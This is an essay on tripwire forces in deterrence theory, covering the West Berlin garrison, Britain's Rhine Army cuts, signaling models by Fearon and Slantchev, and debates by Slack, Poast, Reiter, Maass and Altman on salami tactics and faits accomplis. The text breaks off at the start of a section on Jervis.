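# Tripwire forces: deterring a rival's small encroachments when its aims are uncertain

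## What a tripwire force is and what it is meant to stop

A tripwire force is a body of troops too small to shift the local balance of power or to slow a serious attack by much. A government stations it, usually on an ally's territory, where an attacker cannot advance without fighting it, and expects the loss of these soldiers to trigger a far larger response. The name comes from the wire that sets off a mine when someone walks into it. Strategists took up the idea in the early Cold War, when the United States had promised to defend Western Europe against a superior Soviet army, and have since applied it to places such as South Korea and the Baltic states. Whether such forces deter anyone is disputed.

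The best-known example is the Western garrison in West Berlin, the part of the city that the United States, Britain and France held deep inside East Germany. It had about 12,000 soldiers, some 7,000 of them American. In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, the economist Thomas Schelling asked what so few troops could do against the Red Army. "Bluntly, they can die," he answered. He argued that their deaths would guarantee the fighting did not stop there, because the United States had staked its pride and reputation on them. Schelling thought this made West Berlin one of the most secure military outposts of modern times, though historians working in the Soviet archives have since found no plan to invade it.

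When the US administration asked Congress for authority to station Army divisions in Europe in peacetime, it argued openly that the troops were there to leave Moscow in no doubt that the United States would be involved in a war, not to beat a superior army. Schelling thought the deployment came closer to making the decision to fight than to announcing one already made, because with more soldiers in the path of a Soviet advance than it could bear to lose, the United States would be in the war whether it wanted to be or not.

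Schelling compared the position with the "last clear chance" doctrine in accident law, which holds responsible the party who could still have avoided a collision when the other no longer could. Between two states that both dread a war, the advantage often goes to the one that leaves the last chance to avoid it to the other. In a story Schelling repeats, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev liked to say that Berlin was not worth a war. When someone reminded him that it was not worth a war to him either, he replied that "you are the ones that have to cross a frontier". The garrison reversed this for the western sectors, because Soviet troops would have had to cross the line and start shooting to take them.

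### From observers to denial forces

Deployments of this sort differ in how well they can fight. Unarmed observers, such as the military personnel the United Nations has kept in the Middle East since 1948, can only watch and report. A tripwire force, such as the Berlin garrison, can fight but expects to lose. A denial force is large or capable enough to stop an attack or slow it seriously. NATO's main armies in West Germany in the 1980s, with several hundred thousand troops, were meant to be one.

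How far a force can deny an attacker its goal, rather than serve only as a tripwire, depends on the local balance of power and not on its headcount. In 1958 the United States landed ten or twelve thousand troops in Lebanon, about as many as the Allies kept in Berlin. Schelling did not say how well they could fight, because that would depend on who engaged them, where, and over what issue. They might have stopped much of what a local militia attempted, but they were at most a tripwire against the Soviet army. Schelling cared most that they arrived before any Soviet move, which left Moscow to take the next step and the risk that came with it.

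The scale matters because a defender can deter by denial, convincing the attacker that the attack will fail, or by punishment, convincing it that even a successful attack will bring it more harm than the prize is worth. Two articles by John Foster Dulles, the US Secretary of State, illustrate these methods, although Schelling compares the articles for a somewhat different purpose. In 1954 Dulles proposed to deter by punishment, answering aggression at a time and place of America's own choosing under the policy of "massive retaliation". By 1957 he was describing a form of denial. He hoped that by the 1960s the countries around the Soviet Union and China could hold off a full-scale conventional attack, so that an aggressor would have to choose between failing and starting a nuclear war itself.

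A tripwire force can do almost nothing by itself to stop a rival from taking ground. If it deters an attack, it does so by making a response from forces elsewhere more likely, whether that response is nuclear retaliation or a slow campaign to take the ground back. It therefore deters no better than the forces behind it, and a rival who thinks those forces are weak or far away has little reason to hold back.

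### The problem the force is meant to solve

Few people doubt that a country will fight for its own territory. Schelling observed that no one seemed to question whether federal troops would defend California, but he had heard Frenchmen question whether American troops would defend France. Extended deterrence means deterring an attack on someone other than oneself, usually an ally. As the French doubts illustrate, its weak point is credibility, meaning the rival's belief that the defender will carry out its threat.

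Treaties offer limited protection because governments can reinterpret them. The North Atlantic Treaty lets each member judge for itself what action an attack on an ally requires, and France found a way out of its obligations to Czechoslovakia in 1938. The theory behind tripwire forces is that a government should find it harder to explain away several thousand dead soldiers.

An attacker can try to get around a threat of doubtful credibility with a fait accompli, a gain seized so quickly that the defender must either accept it or start a fight to reverse it. Argentina attempted one in April 1982, when it overran the Falkland Islands in about a day and hoped that Britain would accept the result. Schelling's distinction between deterrence and "compellence" helps explain why speed helps the attacker. A defender can deter by setting the stage and waiting, but to compel, it has to move first, set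 a deadline, and keep up the pressure until the other side gives way. Once the attacker holds the ground, the defender can no longer deter the seizure and must compel a withdrawal, which is usually harder. A tripwire force is meant to deter such a seizure by ensuring that it cannot be bloodless.

An attacker can also use salami tactics, taking a large prize in steps that are each too small to be worth a war. Schelling's example is a child whose parents tell him not to go in the water. He sits on the bank with his feet in, then stands up, then wades, and before long they are calling to him not to swim out of sight. Between states, the steps can pass for accidents. A rival that stops a convoy or flies over a border has an excuse ready in case anyone objects. If nobody does, it has set a precedent. No government goes to war the first time a few drunken soldiers wander across the border, so every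 commitment has a threshold below which it does not apply, and the rival gains by raising that threshold.

West Berlin was a good place to keep the threshold for a response low. It was small, its boundary was exact, and Western troops occupied it, so the Allies could hardly ignore even a minor encroachment. Their commitment to the city as a whole was vaguer, and the garrison protected little beyond West Berlin itself. When East Germany put up the Wall in 1961, the Western governments could interpret their obligation as not requiring force against it, and they chose to do so. Schelling suspected that the Soviets had counted on this.

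The location of the tripwire was also far clearer than the consequences of crossing it. The Allies would presumably try to hold their sectors, then to restore the boundary, then perhaps to reconquer the city, but nobody had specified how they would respond to an assault. Schelling described the threat as a threat to start a process that might quickly get out of hand.

A defender could avoid some of these difficulties by sending an army large enough to win, but that would be expensive and could create a security dilemma, in which steps one state takes for its own safety look threatening to another. If the United States kept several armoured divisions near the Chinese border in a reunified Korea, Beijing could not easily tell whether they were there to defend Korea or to invade China. A few thousand soldiers could not invade China, so they would not raise this doubt, which is one of the main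 attractions of a tripwire force.

### Alarm and commitment

A presence on the ground can serve two separate functions. The alarm function is to detect an encroachment and make it public. The commitment function is to make the defender more likely to respond. The word "tripwire" fits both, since some tripwires ring a bell and others set off a charge, and this ambiguity has caused confusion.

Glenn Snyder, an American political scientist who did much to set out the theory of deterrence, wrote in 1961 that the point of a tripwire in Europe was to implicate the nuclear powers outside the Continent by "something stronger than a treaty contract". It was "not to show that an attack has taken place", because that would be evident as soon as Soviet forces crossed the border.

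In *Letter From Prime Minister Eden to President Eisenhower*, which the US State Department's Office of the Historian dates to July 1956, Anthony Eden had given more weight to the force's role as an alarm. The British prime minister argued that NATO still needed a "shield" of conventional forces, but that the shield's main military purpose was now to deal with local infiltration, prevent intimidation from outside, and "enable aggression to be identified as such".

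The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because the value of the alarm depends on the kind of attack. Snyder's remark holds for an invasion by armoured divisions, which would be obvious without a sentry, but not for "volunteers" who slip into a trouble spot or an East German vehicle that breaks down, or appears to, in the Allied lane of the Autobahn. In such cases, the defender first has to establish whether anything hostile has happened. A government cannot respond to a step it has not noticed, and it will struggle to rally allies against one it cannot prove. Unarmed observers can provide that proof, although sending them commits a government to rather little.

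In the 1950s Chiang Kai-shek, the leader of the Chinese Nationalists on Formosa (now Taiwan), moved a large portion of his best troops to Quemoy, an island just off the Chinese mainland. The troops were barely needed as an alarm, since an assault on the island would have been obvious to everyone. They mattered because they committed him to defending it. He could hardly have evacuated them under fire, so an attack would have left him no choice but to fight and, in Schelling's judgment, would probably have left the United States no choice but to help him.

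### How large a tripwire needs to be: Britain's army in Germany

A force that exists mainly to be attacked has to be large enough that an attacker can neither bypass it nor capture it without a fight. Extra battalions beyond that add little unless there are enough of them to turn the tripwire into a denial force.

After its 1957 defence review, Britain cut the British Army of the Rhine from 77,000 to 64,000 over the following year. Professor Gibbs, an Oxford historian of war, gives these figures in *Behind Britain’s New Defense Policy* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 1957) and adds that observers assumed a further fall to 50,000 by 1960. A common account says ministers examined the force as a tripwire and cut it because it was larger than that role required, but this reasoning is harder to find in the record than the figures are.

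Eden's letter comes closest to it. He asked whether the shield still needed to be able to fight a major land battle, now that the West relied on nuclear weapons both to deter aggression and to deal with it, and he expected the answer to change the shape and size of NATO's forces. Engelsberg Ideas' *Reappraising NATO, 1956 style* recounts that Khrushchev had denounced Stalin in February 1956 and paid a fairly amicable visit to Britain in April, and that Moscow had announced some demobilisation. Eden argued from such signs that the threat of a major conventional attack had receded.

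By April 1957, when the government published its White Paper, Eden had left office and ministers gave other reasons. They held that the frontiers of the free world "must be firmly defended on the ground", which does not describe a tripwire. According to Gibbs, they argued that the greater firepower of tactical nuclear weapons justified the smaller numbers. Duncan Sandys, the Minister of Defence, opened the Commons debate printed as Hansard's *HC Deb 16 April 1957 vol 568 cc1758-878* (1957) by saying that the policy rested on two facts, that Britain could not defend itself against hydrogen bombs and that it could not go on devoting so much of its manpower to defence. He spoke of ending conscription, reducing the armed forces from about 700,000 to about 375,000, and bearing no more than a fair share of the alliance's burden, but did not mention a tripwire. The next year, in the written answer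 in Hansard's *HC Deb 05 November 1958 vol 594 c67W* (1958), Sandys said that Britain would keep 55,000 troops in Germany until the end of 1959, given a stronger balance of payments.

The tripwire account therefore describes part of Eden's thinking fairly well, but it poorly describes how ministers defended the cut, which was largely by citing money and manpower. Tripwire logic still makes such cuts easier, because it sets a minimum size for a force and gives no strong reason to stay far above it.

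### Three kinds of rival

Eden argued for a smaller shield partly because of his judgment about Soviet aims, and any argument for a tripwire must also depend on a judgment about the rival's aims.

A rival that seeks only its own safety would not attack even if the troops were absent, so a tripwire has nothing to prevent, and a deployment, particularly a large one, could frighten the rival into arming or striking first. An opportunist wants more than it has, but only if it can get it with little risk or loss. It behaves like the prober in Schelling's account of salami tactics, who trespasses in a way he can disown and continues unless he meets resistance. A tripwire should have its best chance against an opportunist, since it adds a risk of war to a step that would otherwise have had few consequences. A determined rival has decided to advance despite the consequences. It may expect the larger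 response and accept it, or plan to finish before the response arrives. In either case, the soldiers in the tripwire could die without having deterred anyone, and only a denial force has much chance of stopping the advance.

The defender usually has to choose its force before it knows which of these rivals it faces, and the early signs can look much the same. A convoy halted at a checkpoint may be a nervous border guard's mistake, an opportunist's test, or the first move in a planned campaign. The same government may also behave as a different kind of rival in different places. The Soviet Union sent its army into Hungary in 1956 but never into West Berlin. Years of peace don't reveal which kind of rival the defender faces, because a frontier stays quiet both when an opportunist has decided against encroaching and when the rival never intended to.

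## Theory: how a small force can make a threat believable

A tripwire force can do little against a rival's army, so it has to deter the rival by changing what the rival expects. A simple model of the rival's decision helps show how much those expectations have to change.

### The attacker's threshold

Suppose a rival is deciding whether to seize territory from a defender's ally. If the defender does not intervene, the rival gains V. If the defender intervenes, the rival suffers a net loss of C, after counting the damage of the war and any territory it keeps. The rival believes that the defender will intervene with probability p. If the rival does nothing, its payoff is zero.

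An attack therefore brings V with probability 1 − p and costs C with probability p, so its expected value is (1 − p)V − pC. The rival attacks if this is greater than zero, which happens when

p < V / (V + C).

Suppose, for illustration, that V = 10 and C = 40, so the threshold is 10/50, or 0.20. A deployment that raises p by three percentage points deters the rival only if it pushes p past that threshold. If p rises from 0.10 to 0.13, the average value of an attack to the rival falls from 5 to 3.5, and the rival still attacks. If p rises from 0.18 to 0.21, the value falls from 1 to −0.5, and the rival holds back.

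The effect of a tripwire force depends heavily on how believable the defender's threat was before the troops arrived. A small increase in credibility may be enough to deter a rival that was already close to being deterred, but it won't deter one that was almost certain the defender wouldn't intervene.

A garrison also deters a rival only if the rival believes it makes the defender more likely to fight. If the garrison makes the defender much more likely to fight but the rival doesn't realise it, the defender has taken on a greater risk of war without gaining any deterrence.

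A denial force changes the other terms in the model, V and C. Suppose it could delay the attack until help arrived, raising the rival's loss from 40 to 90. The threshold would fall to 0.10, and a p of 0.13, which was too low before, would now be enough to deter the rival. A tripwire force leaves V and C roughly unchanged, so the case for it depends on its effect on p.

### Why a rival might expect a response

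One reason for p to rise is that soldiers' deaths may anger the public and their leaders enough that they want revenge. But a government could satisfy that desire with a few days of bombing instead of a campaign to recover the ally's territory, and an attacker that expects this may decide that the land is worth taking. In the model, the attacker would expect a response, but one with a small C.

Reputation gives the defender a reason to respond even if nobody is angry. If it abandons its own troops, other rivals may conclude that it would abandon its other allies too. In the *Introduction* to *Untied Hands* (2025), the political scientist Dan Reiter explains that a network of alliances raises the stakes on this view, since failing one ally might damage a state's standing with all of them. Reiter himself rejects this theory, and his objection comes up below.

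Audience costs are the penalty a leader suffers, at home or abroad, for making a threat and then backing down. They differ from revenge in that the audience objects to the leader's conduct, not just the attacker's. A voter who feels no urge to punish the attacker might still think a president incompetent for posting soldiers on a frontier, promising to defend it, and then doing nothing when they were killed.

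The remaining reason is that fighting can grow into a larger war without the defender's leaders choosing one. Schelling called this the threat that leaves something to chance. A rival may doubt that any president would deliberately start a nuclear war over a distant ally, but it can still worry that the fighting could get out of control. For example, the garrison might call for air support, the attacker might strike the airfield, and each government would then be responding to events it did not order. The garrison makes this danger more believable because it ensures that the two armies clash at the start.

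This danger also threatens the defender. *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance*, a formal model of deterrence under nuclear risk, distinguishes two effects of this risk. It makes a challenge more dangerous for the attacker, so it can reinforce a conventional force. But it also makes a conventional war worse for the defender, which may then need more arms before it is willing to fight. Nuclear risk therefore raises C and may lower p. If C rose from 40 to 90, the threshold would be 0.10. But if the same risk also lowered p from 0.21 to 0.08, the rival would still attack.

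### Tied hands and sunk costs

In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997), the political scientist James Fearon distinguished two ways a leader can persuade a rival that a threat is serious. A leader can tie his hands by creating audience costs, which he will suffer if he fails to carry out the threat. He can also sink costs by spending money in advance, for example on mobilising troops, that he can't recover whatever happens next.

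Another made-up example shows the difference from the defender's side. Suppose the rival has attacked, and the defender values fighting at −8 and backing down at −5, so it backs down. If it had spent 4 on a show of resolve beforehand, fighting would be worth −12 and backing down −9, and it would still back down. The spending can persuade a rival only as evidence that the defender cares about the ally, since a government that cared little would probably not have spent the money. If the defender had instead arranged to suffer a penalty of 4 for backing down, fighting would still be worth −8 but backing down would be worth −9, so it would fight.

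In Fearon's game, leaders never bluff with either signal. Once they have tied their hands or sunk costs, they don't back down when challenged. They do better on average by tying their hands, because they then incur no costs if the rival stays put, whereas sunk costs are lost even if deterrence succeeds. But tying hands carries a greater risk of war, because a leader who has done so can no longer easily back down if the rival attacks anyway.

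Fearon mentioned small tripwire forces as a possible way of tying hands, and it is hard to see how else they could work. A few hundred soldiers cost a large state very little, so a rival can infer very little from that sunk cost about how much the state cares.

Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, objected that military moves can both sink costs and tie hands. A government pays for a mobilisation whatever happens, so the costs are sunk. Mobilising also ties its hands, because a better chance of winning makes fighting more attractive compared with backing down. Slantchev pictures a pair of scales, with the payoff from peace on one side and from war on the other. A leader can commit himself to fight by taking weight off the peace side, for example with public statements that engage the national honour, or by adding weight to the war side with troops.

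The table extends the made-up example to include a force that costs 4 and makes the war go better by 5.

| What the defender did beforehand | Value of fighting | Value of backing down | Choice if attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −8 | −5 | Backs down |
| Spent 4 with no military effect | −12 | −9 | Backs down |
| Created a penalty of 4 for backing down | −8 | −9 | Fights |
| Spent 4 on a force that improves the war by 5 | −7 | −9 | Fights |

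In Slantchev's model, one state holds some territory and a challenger may want it. The holder decides how much to spend on its forces, the challenger sees this and decides how much to spend on its own, and each can then back down before a war begins. The more a side has spent relative to its opponent, the more likely it is to win the war.

In one example, the holder would at first rather give up the territory than fight for it, because surrender is worth zero and its best possible war is worth −0.02. It nevertheless spends about 0.37 on its forces. Surrender would now leave it with a loss of 0.37, while fighting would leave it with a loss of about 0.05, so the spending has committed it to fight. The challenger sees this, and also sees that the war would go badly, so it backs down.

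This works because both sides know what the territory is worth to the other. When the holder is unsure how much the challenger wants the territory, it spends only about 0.25. That still makes the holder willing to fight, but it no longer deters the same challenger, and the two go to war. Slantchev writes that "a credible threat to fight cannot buy peace by itself". The threat also has to make war unpleasant enough for the opponent.

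That finding counts against tripwire forces, which by definition do almost nothing to make war more attractive to the holder. Some of Slantchev's cases come close to describing them. When war would be very costly for the holder, it stops trying to deter everyone and keeps a small force that it does not expect to use. Such a force discourages frivolous challenges but generally fails against a challenger that badly wants the territory. A challenger can also build up its own forces, which can make war look so bad for the holder that it is no longer committed to fighting.

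A later dissertation, *Signaling or Safeguarding*, uses another game-theoretic model to argue that spending that also prepares a state for war can be a better signal than tied hands, because it still helps the state if deterrence fails. A tripwire force offers little of this benefit, since the defender would lose the garrison and be hardly better placed to fight.

A defender of tripwires therefore has to show that soldiers' deaths would make peace much less attractive. Slantchev doubted that audience costs could do this. He thought it a heroic assumption that something as vague as national honour could make peace worse than a war that destroys lives and property.

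### Slack's case: nationalism ties the defender's hands

In *Conventional Tripwire Deterrence*, a doctoral dissertation at the University of Chicago, Slack (2018) argues that a tripwire force can deter a conventional invasion, even without the backing of nuclear weapons, if two conditions hold. The defender's people must be nationalist enough to demand a response, and the defender must have the "capacity to escalate", meaning that it can send enough additional forces to stop the attacker from taking or keeping the territory.

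Slack's mechanism starts when uniformed soldiers of one country openly kill those of another. People in the victims' country see the dead as members and symbols of their nation, even if they never met them, so they become angry and want their government to retaliate. More of the public comes to care about national honour and whether the government keeps its word, which raises the audience costs of doing nothing. Leaders may share the anger because they belong to the same national community.

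Slack also thinks that the demand does not depend on personal loss. He cites a finding that British civilians who had not lived through Luftwaffe raids supported the bombing of German cities even more than those who had. He argues that the mechanism applies to authoritarian states as well, because their rulers face nationalist publics that are hard to suppress.

By the time Slack wrote, critics had seriously questioned whether verbal threats create audience costs. Threats are often vague, leaders can claim that new information has changed the situation, and most voters pay little attention to foreign policy. Foreign governments may not understand another country's politics well enough to know how much backing down would hurt its leader. Slack answers that even a small garrison avoids each of these problems. Its location and purpose are plain, its destruction would be front-page news, and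 every government understands nationalism because it has to manage its own.

The argument explains well why the deaths of a garrison's soldiers should matter more than a broken promise, but it is weaker on how much more. Slack deduces his comparison of tripwires with verbal threats from the theory of nationalism. The surveys he cites found greater disapproval of leaders who backed down after casualties, but as he acknowledges, they described leaders who had threatened to make an opponent give something up, not troops who died in the opening attack on an ally. Also, if every country is nationalist, nationalism cannot by itself explain why some governments escalate after losing soldiers and others withdraw.

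Slack claims only that a tripwire deters conventional war. A rival that still wants the territory can use methods that do not involve attacking the garrison.

### Leaders who do not want the war

The political scientists Paul Poast and Dan Reiter argue in *Death Without Deterrence, or Why Tripwire Forces Are Not Enough* (2021) that troop deaths don't reliably bring a larger intervention. The public may want to withdraw instead, as Poast and Reiter argue Americans did after losses in Lebanon in the early 1980s and in Somalia in the early 1990s. They also argue that leaders have to activate the desire for revenge. A president who wants a war can emphasize the dead soldiers and the insult to the flag, while one who doesn't can emphasize the cost of fighting and the risk of more deaths, and may escape most of the blame for backing down.

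Slack replies that a leader could hardly do this after an invading army has killed the garrison in plain view, because he would have little new information to claim. Slack also expects the surge of nationalism to overwhelm any remaining excuse. This seems too confident, since a leader could accept what happened and still argue that a war would make it worse.

A better reply is that a tripwire can deter without making intervention certain. With the numbers used earlier, the rival holds back once it believes p is above 0.20, so deterrence could survive even if leaders found a way to avoid war three times in four. Lebanon and Somalia are also imperfect guides, because the American troops there were caught up in internal conflicts rather than stationed on a treaty ally's border when a foreign army crossed it.

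If leaders have to activate the desire for revenge, the effect of a tripwire should depend on who is in office. The troops' deaths give a leader who already wants to help the ally a powerful argument to use with a reluctant public or legislature, but a leader who never wanted to help can choose not to make that argument. A tripwire would then help most when the government is already fairly willing to fight, and least when the rival has the best reason to doubt its willingness. Survey experiments on how the public reacts to troop deaths have given mixed results, so they do not support the stronger claim that the public would force an unwilling leader into war.

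### Quick seizures

Poast and Reiter's other objection is that an attacker may gamble on a fait accompli even if the deaths would make the defender want to respond. They interpret Stalin's approval of the 1950 invasion of South Korea this way. Once the attacker holds an island or a mountain range, it can fortify its position, and the defender then faces a longer and bloodier war than the one it promised to fight. Democracies are reluctant to enter wars they expect to lose.

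In the table above, a penalty of 4 for backing down was enough to make the defender fight, because fighting was worth −8 and backing down −9. If the attacker's new position made the war worse for the defender by 3, fighting would be worth −11, and the defender would back down despite the penalty. The seizure also helps the attacker if the defender does fight. If better defences cut the attacker's loss from 40 to 15, the threshold would rise from 0.20 to 0.40, and a tripwire that had raised p to 0.30 would no longer deter.

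Slack answers by distinguishing between taking territory and holding it. He argues that a defender far stronger than the attacker does not need to respond quickly. It can build up its forces for months and then drive the attacker out, so an attacker who expects this gains little from an early victory. When the two are about equal, the defender needs forces that it can "snap forward" before the ally falls, and it has to demonstrate them in peacetime through exercises or nearby bases. When the defender is much weaker, it lacks the capacity to escalate, so a tripwire will not deter the attacker.

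This is a good answer for a strong defender, but between equals it removes much of a tripwire's appeal. A government that needs transport aircraft, bases and brigades on short notice is paying for something close to a denial force, even if it keeps most of the soldiers at home. The strength of the objection also depends on the territory. Capturing West Berlin might not have given the Soviet Union much defensive advantage, whereas a fortified island can be very hard to retake.

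Slack's answer also assumes that the attacker judges the defender correctly. According to Poast and Reiter, Japan in 1941, Argentina in 1982 and Iraq in 1990 all wrongly expected the American or British public to accept what they had done. In the model's terms, the true probability of intervention was high, and the democracies did fight, but deterrence failed because the attackers' estimate of that probability was low. A tripwire that fails in this way could be worse for the defender than having none, because it might help draw the country into a war without having done anything to prevent it.

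### Troops that a government can bring home

Another objection, from Reiter's 2025 book, is that governments may not tie their hands in the first place. He argues that leaders dislike giving up the freedom to stay out of a war, since fighting the wrong one could be disastrous, particularly in the nuclear age. They therefore prefer commitments they can get out of. If they come to fear that the deaths of a few soldiers might drag them into a war, they move those soldiers out of danger or withdraw them. If Reiter is right, a rival who sees a small garrison should suspect that the government behind it does not feel very bound by it.

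Part of this objection supports the theory it is meant to challenge. A government would withdraw troops for fear of being dragged into a war only if their deaths could drag it in. That part of the objection is also hard to reconcile with the earlier claim that leaders can talk the public out of revenge, because a leader who was sure of doing so could leave the soldiers where they were.

The threshold model suggests how both claims could be true. Suppose a tripwire raises p from 0.10 to 0.13, and the rival estimates p accurately. If the rival attacks in either case, the tripwire fails to deter it but adds three percentage points to the chance that the defender ends up in an unwanted war. A cautious government could reasonably withdraw such a force.

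The reply is stronger where p is already near the threshold, because there the same three points may prevent the attack. The government then has a good reason to leave the troops in place, though it could still withdraw them. Slack concedes that a tripwire can signal only a defender's immediate intentions, since the defender may later bring its forces home.

But withdrawing troops is much more conspicuous in a crisis than in a quiet year. If a government keeps its soldiers in the rival's path after the rival has begun to threaten them, it has passed up a chance to leave that would have tempted a government unwilling to fight. The rival can therefore learn something about the government's willingness to fight. It can learn much less from a garrison on a calm frontier, because even a government that meant to leave at the first sign of trouble could keep one there.

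## Theory: small encroachments and a rival whose aims are unknown

In the threshold model, an attack is one decision about one prize. A rival using salami tactics divides the prize, so the defender has to decide repeatedly whether a small piece is worth a war.

### Why a large threat fails against a small step

A threat can be too severe for the offence. Schelling gives the example of American tanks sent to control a riot. Their crews could protect them with machine guns, but a crowd may doubt that soldiers would shoot people for getting too close. The tanks therefore carry a mildly electrified bumper. Its shock is much less harmful than a bullet, and nobody has to decide to deliver it.

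Governments rarely have anything so convenient. The political scientist Richard Maass (2021), in *Salami Tactics*, modelled the choice they face after a rival has taken a small step. Write L for what the defender loses in this step, F for the further losses it expects if it lets the step pass, R for the cost of retaliating, and q for the chance that retaliation reverses the losses. The defender accepts the step when

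R > q(L + F).

Suppose a defender values an ally's territory at 50 and would lose 20 by retaliating, with an even chance of success. If the rival seizes everything at once, retaliation saves 25 on average, so the defender fights. If the rival takes a slice worth 2 and the defender expects no further seizures, retaliation saves only 1 on average. The defender gives up the slice, and by the same reasoning it could give up all 25 slices one at a time.

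The defender would do better to look ahead. If it is more than about 79% sure that the rival means to take the other 48 as well, it should fight over the first slice. But few governments could be that sure from one moved border fence. If retaliation can save only what is left, waiting for better evidence reduces what the defender can gain by fighting. Once the rival has taken six slices, only 38 is left. An even chance of saving 38 is worth 19, which is too little to justify fighting even if the defender has become certain of the rival's aims.

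The rival therefore has good reason to keep the defender's estimate of F low. It can appeal to a principle that others accept, as Hitler did when he used national self-determination to justify annexing Austria. It can also pass the step off as an accident or the work of private citizens. Maass points out that such stories help the people in the defender's government who would rather let the matter drop.

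Maass's first remedy is to make R smaller by using sanctions, cyber operations or the seizure of something the rival values elsewhere. Retaliation is more believable when R is small, but these measures often have little chance of reversing the loss. Maass thinks Vladimir Putin probably expected sanctions when Russia annexed Crimea in 2014 and went ahead because he valued the peninsula more than avoiding them. The Russian prime minister put the cost of the sanctions at more than $100 billion by the end of 2015, which was probably more than Putin had expected, but Russia kept Crimea.

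### How a garrison changes the choice

Maass's model has no term for a garrison, but it is easy to add one. If the rival cannot take the slice without killing the defender's soldiers, the defender suffers an extra penalty, K, for letting the slice go. It now retaliates when R < q(L + F) + K. In the example, any K above 19 makes the defender fight for a slice worth 2, even if it is sure that the rival wants nothing more. K does not shrink with the slice, so the rival gains nothing by taking smaller slices and has to either stop or start shooting.

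In the lecture notes *National Security Strategy*, Slantchev (2014) uses a hypothetical Soviet campaign against West Berlin to illustrate the problem the garrison faced. Moscow sends military advisers to East Germany, then tank brigades to train the East Germans. After some staged incidents on the edge of West Berlin, it sends a division to keep order. It then closes the corridor to the city as an exercise of sovereignty, and finally East Germany offers to feed the population. Each move has a harmless explanation, but by the end the Soviets control West Berlin.

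According to Slantchev, American troops in Europe served against such a campaign both as the familiar tripwire and as a "plate glass". The Soviets would have had to come in enough strength to overcome them, so nobody could have mistaken an invasion for a training mission. The plate glass is useful even to a defender that has not decided whether to fight, because it removes doubt about what the rival is doing.

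Slantchev had in mind a contingent whose destruction would have killed tens of thousands of Americans. A patrol of thirty is a much weaker tripwire, and a rival that attacked it might still claim it was an accident. He also says the method did not work outside Europe as it did there. Even in his own example, the garrison would not have blocked every step, because the Soviets could have closed the corridor without attacking anyone.

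### The search for gaps

The political scientist Dan Altman studied this kind of manoeuvre in "Advancing without Attacking" (2018). Scholars had usually explained crises as contests of resolve, in which each side tries to convince the other that it will fight. Altman argued that states often gain ground instead by looking for moves that don't cross the other side's red lines, the limits beyond which it would respond with force. The most important red line is usually the use of force itself, since neither side wants to fire first.

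Altman's talk *Is the Fait Accompli the Primary Challenge for Deterrence* (2018) uses a robber and a rich man to show how a fait accompli differs from force and threats. The robber can shoot the man and take his wallet, or threaten to shoot unless he hands it over. He can also grab the wallet and bet that the man will not attack him to get it back. Unlike the threat, which works only if the man believes it, the grab can succeed without a believable threat, although the robber may need one afterwards to keep the wallet.

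A garrison blocks a land grab only where it is stationed, so a rival's simplest response is to go around it. Altman called the absence of a Japanese tripwire on the Senkaku Islands, which both Japan and China claim, a serious vulnerability. A gap can also open for a few days. He warned that China might occupy positions in the Spratly Islands of the South China Sea without firing a shot while the other claimants had evacuated them because of severe weather. In his doctoral thesis, *Red lines and faits accomplis in interstate coercion and crisis* (2015), Altman found that two-thirds of land grabs since 1918 had targeted a geographical grey area, such as an unclear border or an awkwardly placed island.

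A blockade makes a garrison's position expensive to maintain without attacking it. When the Soviet Union closed the land routes to West Berlin in 1948, the Western powers could break through on the ground, probably by force, or let the city run short. They supplied it by air instead, which left Soviet commanders to decide whether to shoot down unarmed transport planes. Each side was trying to put the other in the position of having to fire first.

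In crowding, which works at closer range, a rival brings patrols, ships or construction so near to an outpost that the soldiers can barely move without a confrontation. No single patrol justifies opening fire, but after a year of them the outpost may control little beyond its own fence. Maass describes how China used patrols and construction in this way to change daily life around the Spratlys.

A rival can also send people who are not, or do not appear to be, its soldiers. The men who took over Crimea wore no insignia. Two centuries earlier, rebels at Baton Rouge caught the Spanish authorities unprepared and helped the United States acquire part of Florida. Civilians pose a particular problem for a tripwire, because the theory relies on a foreign army openly killing the garrison's soldiers. If a crowd surrounds the barracks, the soldiers may have to choose between staying inside and shooting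 civilians.

Planners do not find every gap in advance. According to AICGS's *Alliance Relations and Berlin* (2021), the US Department of Defense developed more than 120 contingency plans during the Berlin crisis of 1961, and none of them anticipated a wall inside the Soviet sector. Altman and Miller look for similar gaps in the possible red lines for a country seeking nuclear weapons, such as a ban on enriching uranium, on building a weapon or on testing one. A red line set late in a weapons programme leaves the country more room to advance, since a country told only not to test can still build a bomb.

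Gaps matter partly because they give the defender a way out. Schelling thought that when deterrence failed, it was usually because someone had seen an option that the American government had not ruled out for itself. A blockade or a crowd of civilians leaves the defender several such options, all less frightening than war.

### When firing first is not a bright line

Altman's contest depends on both sides being reluctant to shoot. South Asian Voices' *Advancing without Attacking in India-Pakistan Conflict Dynamics*, a review of his article, objects that neither India nor Pakistan is so reluctant. In 1999 Pakistani troops slipped through gaps in India's defences near Kargil, in the disputed region of Kashmir, and occupied positions without overt force. This was a clear case of advancing without attacking, but India began using force as soon as it discovered the troops, and Pakistan lost its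 gains.

The review itself contains evidence that India and Pakistan were still manoeuvring below a red line, though a higher one. India confined the fighting to the Kargil sector, whereas after a similar infiltration in 1965 it had sent its army across the international border. Several scholars attribute the difference to Pakistan's nuclear weapons. In 2016 India raided militant camps on the Pakistani side but kept the operation well short of what was likely to provoke a nuclear response.

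This is a particular problem for tripwires. A garrison turns a gradual advance into a yes-or-no choice only if killing its soldiers would be shocking. Along a frontier where the two armies often exchange fire, a few more deaths may seem routine.

Maass and Altman draw different lessons from this. Maass thinks that salami tactics usually target places the defender cares little about, so the defender will probably lack the will to fight afterwards. He prefers forces that can hold up an advance themselves. Altman thinks tripwires are often the best tool against a fait accompli, with West Berlin as the precedent, though he doubts that American ones are always worth the risks. In the terms used above, they disagree about the size of K. Maass's doubt is more convincing in marginal places, where leaders can more easily argue that the dead soldiers should never have been there. But a denial force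 covering every marginal place would cost a great deal, as he admits, and governments are least willing to pay for one in such places.

### Two ways to misread a rival

A defender that sees a new fence or an unusual patrol may not know whether it is in such a contest. The political scientist Robert Jervis described the two ways to misjudge this in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976).

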